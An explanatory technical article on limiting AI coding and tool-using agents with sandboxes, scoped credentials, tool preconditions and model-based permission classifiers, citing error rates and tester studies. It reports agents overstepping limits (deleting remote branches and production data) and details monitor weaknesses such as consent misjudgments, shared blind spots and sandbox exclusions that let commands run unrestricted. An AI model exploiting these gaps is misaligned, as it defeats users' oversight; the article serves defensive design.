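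Even some safety properties can't be enforced. For example, no monitor can guarantee that a program never waits more than ten seconds for a file, because the monitor can't stop the clock. The monitor also has to receive every relevant step, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. In the example about messages, Schneider notes that whoever writes the policy has to identify every way of sending one, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

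### How early system-call filters went wrong

That last requirement caused trouble for Janus, a research sandbox from the 1990s. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the mistakes he and others made while building it. When a program made a sensitive system call, a small addition to the kernel paused the program and passed the details to an ordinary program, also called Janus, which decided whether to allow the call.

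Janus's decisions depended on the state of the system, and at first it kept its own record of that state. One policy let a web server accept connections over one network protocol, TCP, but not another, UDP. Janus recorded the protocol of each connection point when the server created it. But Unix programs refer to these points by number, and they can make an existing number refer to a different point. Janus did not update its record when that happened, so it could approve a UDP connection that was recorded as TCP. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and several other people had looked it over, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later.

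Janus read system calls rather than command text, but it still checked them against the wrong state. Its developers changed Janus to query the kernel for the protocol each time, instead of adding the missing case to their record. They made a similar change for file names. Janus had resolved paths like `../foo` itself, but its code missed some of the ways the result can vary between processes. In the later version, the kernel resolved the path for the process that had made the request.

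Another problem was the delay between Janus checking a call and the kernel carrying it out. Something could change in between, as with the conveyor in D'Agati and colleagues' tests. Linux, Windows and macOS have since built sandboxing into the kernel, partly to avoid problems like these, according to lecture notes from MIT. The kernel then checks a request against the state it is about to act on, so it doesn't need a second copy of that state.

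Current sandboxes still have parts outside the kernel, and these seem weaker. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself.

### Two pushes to the same host

After Ana's agent corrects the date format, it might upload the work with `git push origin date-fix`, which adds a branch (a separate line of versions) to the team's server. If it runs `git push --force origin main` instead, it replaces the team's main branch with Ana's copy and drops any versions her colleagues have uploaded since she last downloaded theirs.

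| | `git push origin date-fix` | `git push --force origin main` |
|---|---|---|
| Files that git uses | The project's git folder | The project's git folder |
| Host that git contacts | The team's code host | The team's code host |
| Content of the connection | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Result on the server | A new branch | Colleagues' versions missing from the main branch |

The sandbox can use only the information in the first three rows, so it has to allow both pushes or neither. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname and does not decrypt the traffic. An experimental setting decrypts the traffic but adds no content filtering.

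A permission rule for `git push --force *` would catch the second push in its usual form. Text rules are still useful with a sandbox, because Claude Code applies deny rules, and ask rules for particular commands, to sandboxed commands too. But they can't separate harmless pushes from harmful ones in every case. If the agent force-pushes its own `date-fix` branch, the push is harmless unless a colleague has added something to the branch in the meantime, and neither the command's text nor the host's name shows whether that has happened.

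After data left through an address that its product needed to contact, Anthropic began to regard each entry in its list of permitted domains as permission to use every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Write access to a folder is similarly broad, so a sandbox that lets an agent edit the project also lets it overwrite uncommitted work there with `git reset --hard`. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can narrow this access with a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them.

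### Credentials and checks by the remote service

Unlike the sandbox, the server that receives a push has the current contents of the branch, so it can check whether the push would discard anything. It can also refuse forced pushes to the main branch, whichever program sends them. Similarly, Amazon's servers enforce the deletion protection that Grigorev turned on after losing his database.

The server also decides what each account may do, so the credentials an agent can reach matter as much as the commands it runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment provides. If the token in the PocketOS accident had been read-only, the agent could not have used it to delete the storage, however it wrote the request.

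Claude Code can hide chosen credential files from sandboxed commands and remove chosen variables from their environment. It can also mask a credential by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to hosts that the user has approved. Masking keeps a program from revealing the credential to anyone else, but it doesn't limit what the program can do with the credential at those hosts. If the credential permits deleting a database, the program can still delete it.

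Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. The user's credentials stay outside, and the virtual machine gets a session token with fewer permissions. This token can expire or be withdrawn without affecting the user's access. Many services offer tokens limited to one project or to read-only access, but someone has to choose the limits, and a broad token is usually quicker to set up.

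### Tools with typed arguments and preconditions

A developer can also replace the shell, for some actions, with tools that each do one thing. A tool for uploading Ana's work might look like this:

```python
def upload_branch(branch: str):
    if branch not in task_branches:
        raise PermissionError("Not a branch for this task")
    subprocess.run(["git", "push", "origin", branch])
```

The model supplies only the name of a branch. The type `str` means that the name must be text, and the second line sets a precondition, so the tool acts only if the branch is on a list that the harness keeps for the current task. The developer wrote the rest of the command in advance, with no option to force the upload, so git refuses the push if it would discard a colleague's versions.

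This limits the agent only if it has no other way to upload. If the agent also has a shell with network access and Ana's token, it can bypass the tool. The shell therefore has to run in a sandbox without the token, and the tool has to run outside that sandbox. Git runs hooks during a push, so the sandbox must also stop the agent from editing them, as Claude Code's sandbox already does.

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker recommends the same arrangement for agents in the cloud. He works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells the products he describes. The agent runs in an environment that can send data only to a gateway, which checks each tool call against a policy. His sample policy lets one named user issue refunds below 500. A prompt can't change this limit because the model doesn't enforce it.

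The limit of 500 works well even though the gateway reads only the request, because the amount is a number with a fixed meaning and the refund tool can only issue refunds. The gateway doesn't have to account for other ways of writing the same action. Brooker also mentions a better policy, which allows only one refund per order and caps it at the original price. Enforcing that policy requires access to current records of the order's price and earlier refunds, as well as the requested amount.

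The records may also change between approval and action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues at a security company, proposes tying each approval to one exact action and checking its conditions again when the agent uses it. Each approval works only once. In a test on a small model of a financial transfer, 32 processes tried to use the same approval at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. The proposal doesn't guarantee that the evidence behind an approval is true, or that the agent has no other way to cause the same effect.

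### An identity check in a simulated bank

Where software checks a precondition can matter more than the precondition itself. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues tested this with customer-service agents in a simulated bank in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026). A second model played the customer in 97 tasks, such as disputing a transaction or closing an account. A task succeeded only if the agent made the required calls and left the bank's database in exactly the right state. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before it changed anything.

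One version of the agent worked through fixed phases, including verification, planning and execution. Ordinary software chose the phase from its record of the conversation and limited the tools available in each. If the agent reached the execution phase without having verified the customer, the software sent it back. The agent could still break this rule, because the software sometimes assigned the wrong phase, and a change requested in another phase could go through unchecked.

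Lim and colleagues then removed the phases and attached the same condition to the tools. Whenever the agent called a tool that would change something, the software looked for an earlier successful verification. If there was none, it blocked the call and told the agent to verify the customer first. They compared the versions using the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which received all the bank documents it needed for each task:

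| | No added check | Check between phases | Check at the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks evaluated | 93 | 90 | 96 |
| Tasks with a change before verification | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 46.2% | 20.0% | 49.0% |
| Cost per task | $0.009 | $0.016 | $0.022 |

With the check at the tool, the agent made all 467 changes after verification. This follows from the design, provided the software recognises every tool that can change something. The success rate is more informative, since a strict check might have left the agent stuck. The agent completed about as many tasks as the one without a check, and the difference of about three points could be chance. Each task cost about two and a half times as much, partly because some conversations became longer.

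DeepSeek-v4-Pro rarely broke the rule even without the tool check. The 4.3% and 4.4% in the table amount to four tasks each, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much harm the check would prevent. The check would prevent more violations with a model like Claude Haiku 4.5, which made a change before verification in 41.7% of tasks. It would have ruled these violations out, but Lim and colleagues didn't test it on Haiku. They did try written instructions, which reduced Haiku's violation rate to 15.6%, but its success rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%.

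These rates also depend on which model plays the simulated customer. Qwen3.5-Flash broke the rule in 32.0% of tasks with a weaker model as the customer and in 10.4% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the customer.

The check only verifies the customer, so it doesn't correct a wrong amount or account number. Without the check, about 28% of DeepSeek-v4-Pro's changes had the wrong details. Even with it, the agent failed about half the tasks.

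### When the limits block the work

Developers have good reason to complain that such limits take effort to set up and interfere with their work. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. On macOS, git can't upload over SSH, a common way of connecting to code hosts, and Terraform may fail to make secure connections. Most database drivers can't use the proxy, so they can't reach a database even on a permitted host.

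In Ana's project, the sandbox would have prevented the new test script from connecting to the team's shared database and emptying it. But under the default settings, her colleague's tests would also have failed, even though they used a harmless database on his own laptop. Both developers would then have wanted to run `npm test` outside the sandbox.

Claude Code can exclude listed commands from the sandbox, which lets them run with the developer's full access. The list uses the same patterns as permission rules, so it has the same problem of matching text. A pattern that is too narrow does little harm, because the command stays in the sandbox and fails, but one that is too broad lets commands run without any of the limits described so far. Anthropic warns that if a pattern covers a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it without restrictions. An ordinary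 allow rule can have a similar effect, because it also approves retrying a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Users can turn off these retries.

A disposable test database with its own password would be a better remedy for Ana. The tests would still need to run outside the sandbox, but the script can't empty the shared database if that database's password isn't stored anywhere on her computer. Setting this up takes someone about an hour, and it saves time only if it prevents an accident.

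The sandbox does save time elsewhere. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, but doesn't explain how it measured this. A list of hosts is also much easier to complete than a list of commands, because a project may need only a few hosts, and they change less often than the commands an agent writes. OpenAI says its network policy for Codex allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

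Isolation can also hide what an agent does from the people who need to monitor it. Companies often install software that watches their computers for signs of attack, but that software can't see inside the virtual machine that Claude Cowork uses. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

These drawbacks seem worth accepting for most projects, provided someone maintains the exceptions. They are harder to justify for an agent that only edits text and asks before doing anything else.

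### Which of these limits work like an interlock

An industrial interlock measures the dangerous condition itself, covers hazards that somebody has analysed, fails safe and works regardless of what the operator wants. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a check by the system that carries out the action. For example, a code host can reject any upload that would discard versions from the main branch. It compares the upload with the current branch, and the agent can't supply a false reading. The check works as an interlock only if the agent's credentials don't let it turn the check off.

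A tool with a precondition can meet the same standard for one action. The check in the simulated bank covered a known hazard, didn't depend on the model's intentions and blocked the change when no verification was on record. It would stop being an interlock if the agent could change the database another way, or if the tool that recorded verifications relied only on the model's claim that they had happened.

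A sandbox restricts where a process can write or connect. The kernel checks what the process actually tries to do, which is a large improvement on reading the command, but it doesn't check whether a permitted write or connection does harm. Whether a sandbox fails safe depends on its settings. By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, so a user who relies on the sandbox should choose the setting that makes Claude Code exit instead. A limited credential similarly blocks some actions entirely and puts no conditions on the rest.

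Preconditions are practical for a bank's agent. The simulated one had 65 tools, and its developers could say what each one did. Nobody has worked out the preconditions for a program that a coding agent has just written. A developer can restrict which files, hosts and accounts the program reaches, but it can still do something the user didn't want within those limits.

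## Letting a model judge what a command will do

A sandbox can keep an agent's programs inside a project folder, but it can't determine whether the user wanted the changes they make there. That depends on the user's request, which is in ordinary language that neither a pattern nor a kernel can interpret. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub each began using a second language model to decide which of an agent's actions could go ahead without a person's approval. Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode in March as a research preview for teams. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive terminal sessions now start in this mode on every plan.

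Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for agents that try to help but go too far. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote server, and another that tried to alter the structure of a production database.

### What Claude Code's classifier reviews

In auto mode, Claude Code settles most actions before the classifier, the second model, receives anything:

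1. The user's deny, ask and narrow allow rules apply as usual.
2. File reads and edits inside the project folder run, since the user can review the edits later in git.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

Changes to git's own folder go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches. Claude Code still checks the text of commands for deletions of the user's home folder or the whole file system. When it recognises one, it doesn't leave the decision to the classifier by default, and no allow rule can approve the command.

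The classifier receives the user's messages, the standing instructions in `CLAUDE.md` and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's remarks and, with some exceptions, the results of its tool calls. Anthropic didn't want the agent's claims to influence the classifier's decision, since the agent might have written, for example, that the user had already approved a deletion. Removing the results also keeps out instructions planted in files and web pages. The classifier did worse on a set of overreaching actions when Anthropic included both the remarks and the results. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

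The classifier therefore can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked the number up or invented it.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action's effects, not just the wording of the command. The classifier should treat commands joined with `&&` as a single action. If a Python script assembles a shell command, the classifier should work out that command from the agent's earlier calls.

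The classifier then compares the action with a list of things to block, a list of exceptions and the user's request. Users and employers can add to both lists in plain prose, and their entries can include reasons, which a text rule can't use. For example, a sample entry in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* allows deployment to a staging environment (a copy of the system for trying out changes) because that environment is isolated from production and resets every night.

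In the March version, the classifier worked in two stages. First, the model answered only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the result was to block, the model read the same material again and reasoned through the case before deciding. Most actions needed only the first stage, which took less computation. In most current sessions, the classifier scores each action on an internal severity scale instead of writing an explanation.

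When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Codex's Auto-review and Copilot's assisted permissions

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex runs most commands inside its sandbox without review, and a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as a blocked network connection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and asked the user about the other three. In manual mode, it would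 have asked the user about all 720.

OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because the main agent is meant to finish the task, which could lead it to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one action should run. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it receives relevant tool results, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* it can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It may therefore have more information about the state of the machine, but it also reads more text that a stranger could have written.

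Auto-review does not check actions inside the sandbox. If Codex overwrites a developer's unsaved work in the project folder, where it has permission to write, the reviewer never receives a request.

GitHub (2026) made assisted permissions generally available in Copilot on 26 October. When Copilot requests permission to run a command, use a file path or open a web address, a language model evaluates the request. If the model classifies the request as clearly safe, it proceeds. Otherwise, Copilot asks the user. Existing permissions and employers' rules still apply. This system interrupts the user more often than a reviewer that sends refusals back to the agent, but it lets the user decide the doubtful cases.

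Microsoft, whose code editor offers the same feature, warns that the model's assessment can be wrong and doesn't replace the user's judgement. It is hard to tell how often the assessment is wrong. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) points out that GitHub hasn't published the rules the model applies or how often people overrule it.

### How often the classifier is wrong

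Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. It used 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless actions. To measure how often it missed dangerous ones, Anthropic used 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, plus 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
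| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out data missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. The first stage flagged roughly 850 ordinary calls, and the second released all but about 40 of them. It also released about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

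The 17% is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set can't include overreaching that nobody noticed.

Because overreaching is rare, most blocks are probably false alarms even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If 10 actions in 10,000 overreach, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. This is tolerable only because a false alarm usually makes the agent try once more rather than ending the session.

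Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and approved 99.1% of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI used artificial cases to test for overreaching, so the 90.3% isn't evidence that Auto-review catches it better than Anthropic's classifier.

Anthropic considers auto mode's miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

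### Knowing the effect but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a forced push, a deletion or a change to infrastructure as dangerous, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review) but didn't mention a forced push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier counted that as permission for the new one.

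If the misses examined were the nine or so from the set of 52, "most" could mean as few as five. But the finding makes sense, because you can't tell from a command's effect whether the user consented to it. Suppose Ana's agent force-pushes her branch and discards an old version. That's fine if she asked for it, but not if she only asked the agent to tidy the branch, even though the command, the server and the result are the same in both cases.

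The formula for the factory commands, σ(c, s), gave the correct verdict for a command c in a state s. For an agent, it needs a third input, u, for what the user has authorised:

σ(c, s, u).

A classifier can get the first two right and still return the wrong verdict. Perfectly predicting what the command will do would not have prevented the misses that involved consent.

Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but as of March it had found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its current documentation defines consent more narrowly. To clear a block, the user must name the action and the specific detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough if the user doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the classifier will block the next one. The classifier blocks some actions, such as sending private data outside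 the organisation, even if the user approves them.

Auto-review similarly treats an action's effect separately from the user's consent. In OpenAI's account of how it uses Auto-review internally, the reviewer can approve a low-risk action on its own, but a high-risk action needs enough authorisation from the user.

These stricter definitions should prevent some misses, but the documentation gives no new miss rate. The definitions also require users to phrase their approval more exactly than they would with a colleague. If a user answers "yes, go ahead" to a vague question, the agent may remain blocked.

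### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Many of the people auto mode replaces approve nearly every prompt anyway. To compare the classifier with them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

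The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

Asking the tester about the 116 commands that the classifier allowed would have stopped only six of them, or about 5%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, so the ones it missed may also have been harder for people to recognise.

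The testers became less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The gap of 800 to 6 is too large to be chance, but the study has limits. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, designed the comparison and published it when it made auto mode the default. The testers were not working in their own projects, so they had no work to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a week's work, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

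The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study mostly tests whether the tester or classifier notices a danger. It provides little evidence on the subtler question of consent, where the classifier made most of its examined mistakes in March. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, although the low false-alarm rate in March makes that explanation unlikely.

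Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to such use of their data. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence that the mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Both percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged.

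### Showing the classifier the state

Some commands are safe or harmful depending on the state of the machine and the systems connected to it, so a classifier can't judge them from their text alone. In August, Anthropic described two changes that address this by giving the classifier facts about the machine and those systems.

Before a git command that could destroy uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and gives the classifier the result. In the example of the agent that resets a folder 200 times, the classifier could then allow the harmless resets and block the ones that would destroy somebody's edits.

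Because the harness runs the check, the agent can't misreport the state of the folder, as it could if a rule relied on what the model had written. A developer could still save new edits between the check and the reset, making the result out of date.

Anthropic says the other change makes auto mode check whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent pushes code to it. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one may disclose it to everyone. The classifier also trusts only the destinations that the project had when the session started, and treats any that the agent adds during the session as external.

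Sometimes the classifier lacks a fact it needs to judge a command. For example, a command might delete everything in a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If nothing in the conversation sets that variable, the classifier blocks the command. The agent can then look up the value and write the full path into a new command, which the classifier can judge. This would help prevent mistakes like the one in the Steam script. But the classifier doesn't block a push just because nobody has established whether the repository is public. Writing out a path takes the agent a few seconds, whereas blocking every push to a repository of unknown visibility would stop a lot of ordinary work.

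These checks cover only the facts Anthropic has thought to supply. The classifier blocks `terraform destroy` by default, which might have given Grigorev a second chance to save his database. But he believed the command would delete only the duplicates. If he had told the agent to destroy the duplicates with Terraform, the classifier might have treated that as consent. Anthropic doesn't describe any check of Terraform's state file that would show the command would now delete the course platform.

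Ana's test run would probably get through as well, because her narrow rule for `npm test` lets the command skip the classifier. She could turn on a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier. This would add some delay, and the classifier still wouldn't receive her colleague's reset script.

A developer can give the classifier more facts with a small program that runs after a tool call and adds a note. For Ana, the note could identify the database in the project's settings. But somebody first has to realise that the choice of database matters.

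### Errors that nobody can predict

Users can read a text rule and test in advance which commands it matches, but they can't test every verdict a language model might give. When Claude Code's classifier blocks something, users often get only a fixed message or the name of a category as an explanation. Both problems make a model's mistakes harder to find and correct than a misplaced asterisk in a pattern. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and OpenAI doesn't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

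Claude Code deals with part of this problem by applying deny rules first. Neither the classifier nor the user's request can override them, so developers can still make refusals predictable where they need to. For other commands, predictability may be less useful than it seems, because an allow rule for `python *` always lets a Python program run, even if the program deletes a database.

The classifier may also give different verdicts on the same command. It should do so when the state or the user's request has changed, but verdicts can also change for worse reasons. If a user writes "don't push" and the harness later shortens the record of a long session, the classifier may lose that message and stop enforcing it. Changing the model can also change verdicts. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier in March and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so the March error rates may no longer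 apply.

Developers can measure how much the classifier's verdicts vary by giving it the same cases many times, though one reassuring run proves little. Claude Code fails safely by denying the action if Anthropic's server doesn't return a verdict.

Shared blind spots are a more serious worry. Claude usually judges Claude, and an OpenAI model judges another OpenAI model. If both misunderstand a situation in the same way, the second adds little protection. Suppose the agent overreaches in a fraction a of its actions, and the classifier misses a fraction m of those. The harmful fraction is then

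a × m.

The classifier tends to miss the same things the agent got wrong, which increases m. Anthropic's 17% already includes some of this effect, because Claude had proposed all 52 overreaching actions in real sessions. OpenAI's rate may not include it, because it comes from artificial cases. Neither figure includes mistakes that people also failed to recognise. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

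A different model judging the commands might share fewer of the agent's blind spots. But Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting both risk and the user's intentions, so a weaker model could be a poor substitute. Having people judge the commands instead brings back the inattention that the tester study measured. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

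A sandbox offers a check that doesn't depend on any model's understanding. In auto mode, Claude can list the hosts that a sandboxed command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. If the classifier approves, Claude Code allows connections to those hosts for that command only. Even if the classifier misunderstands what the program will do, the program can't contact a host that isn't on the list.
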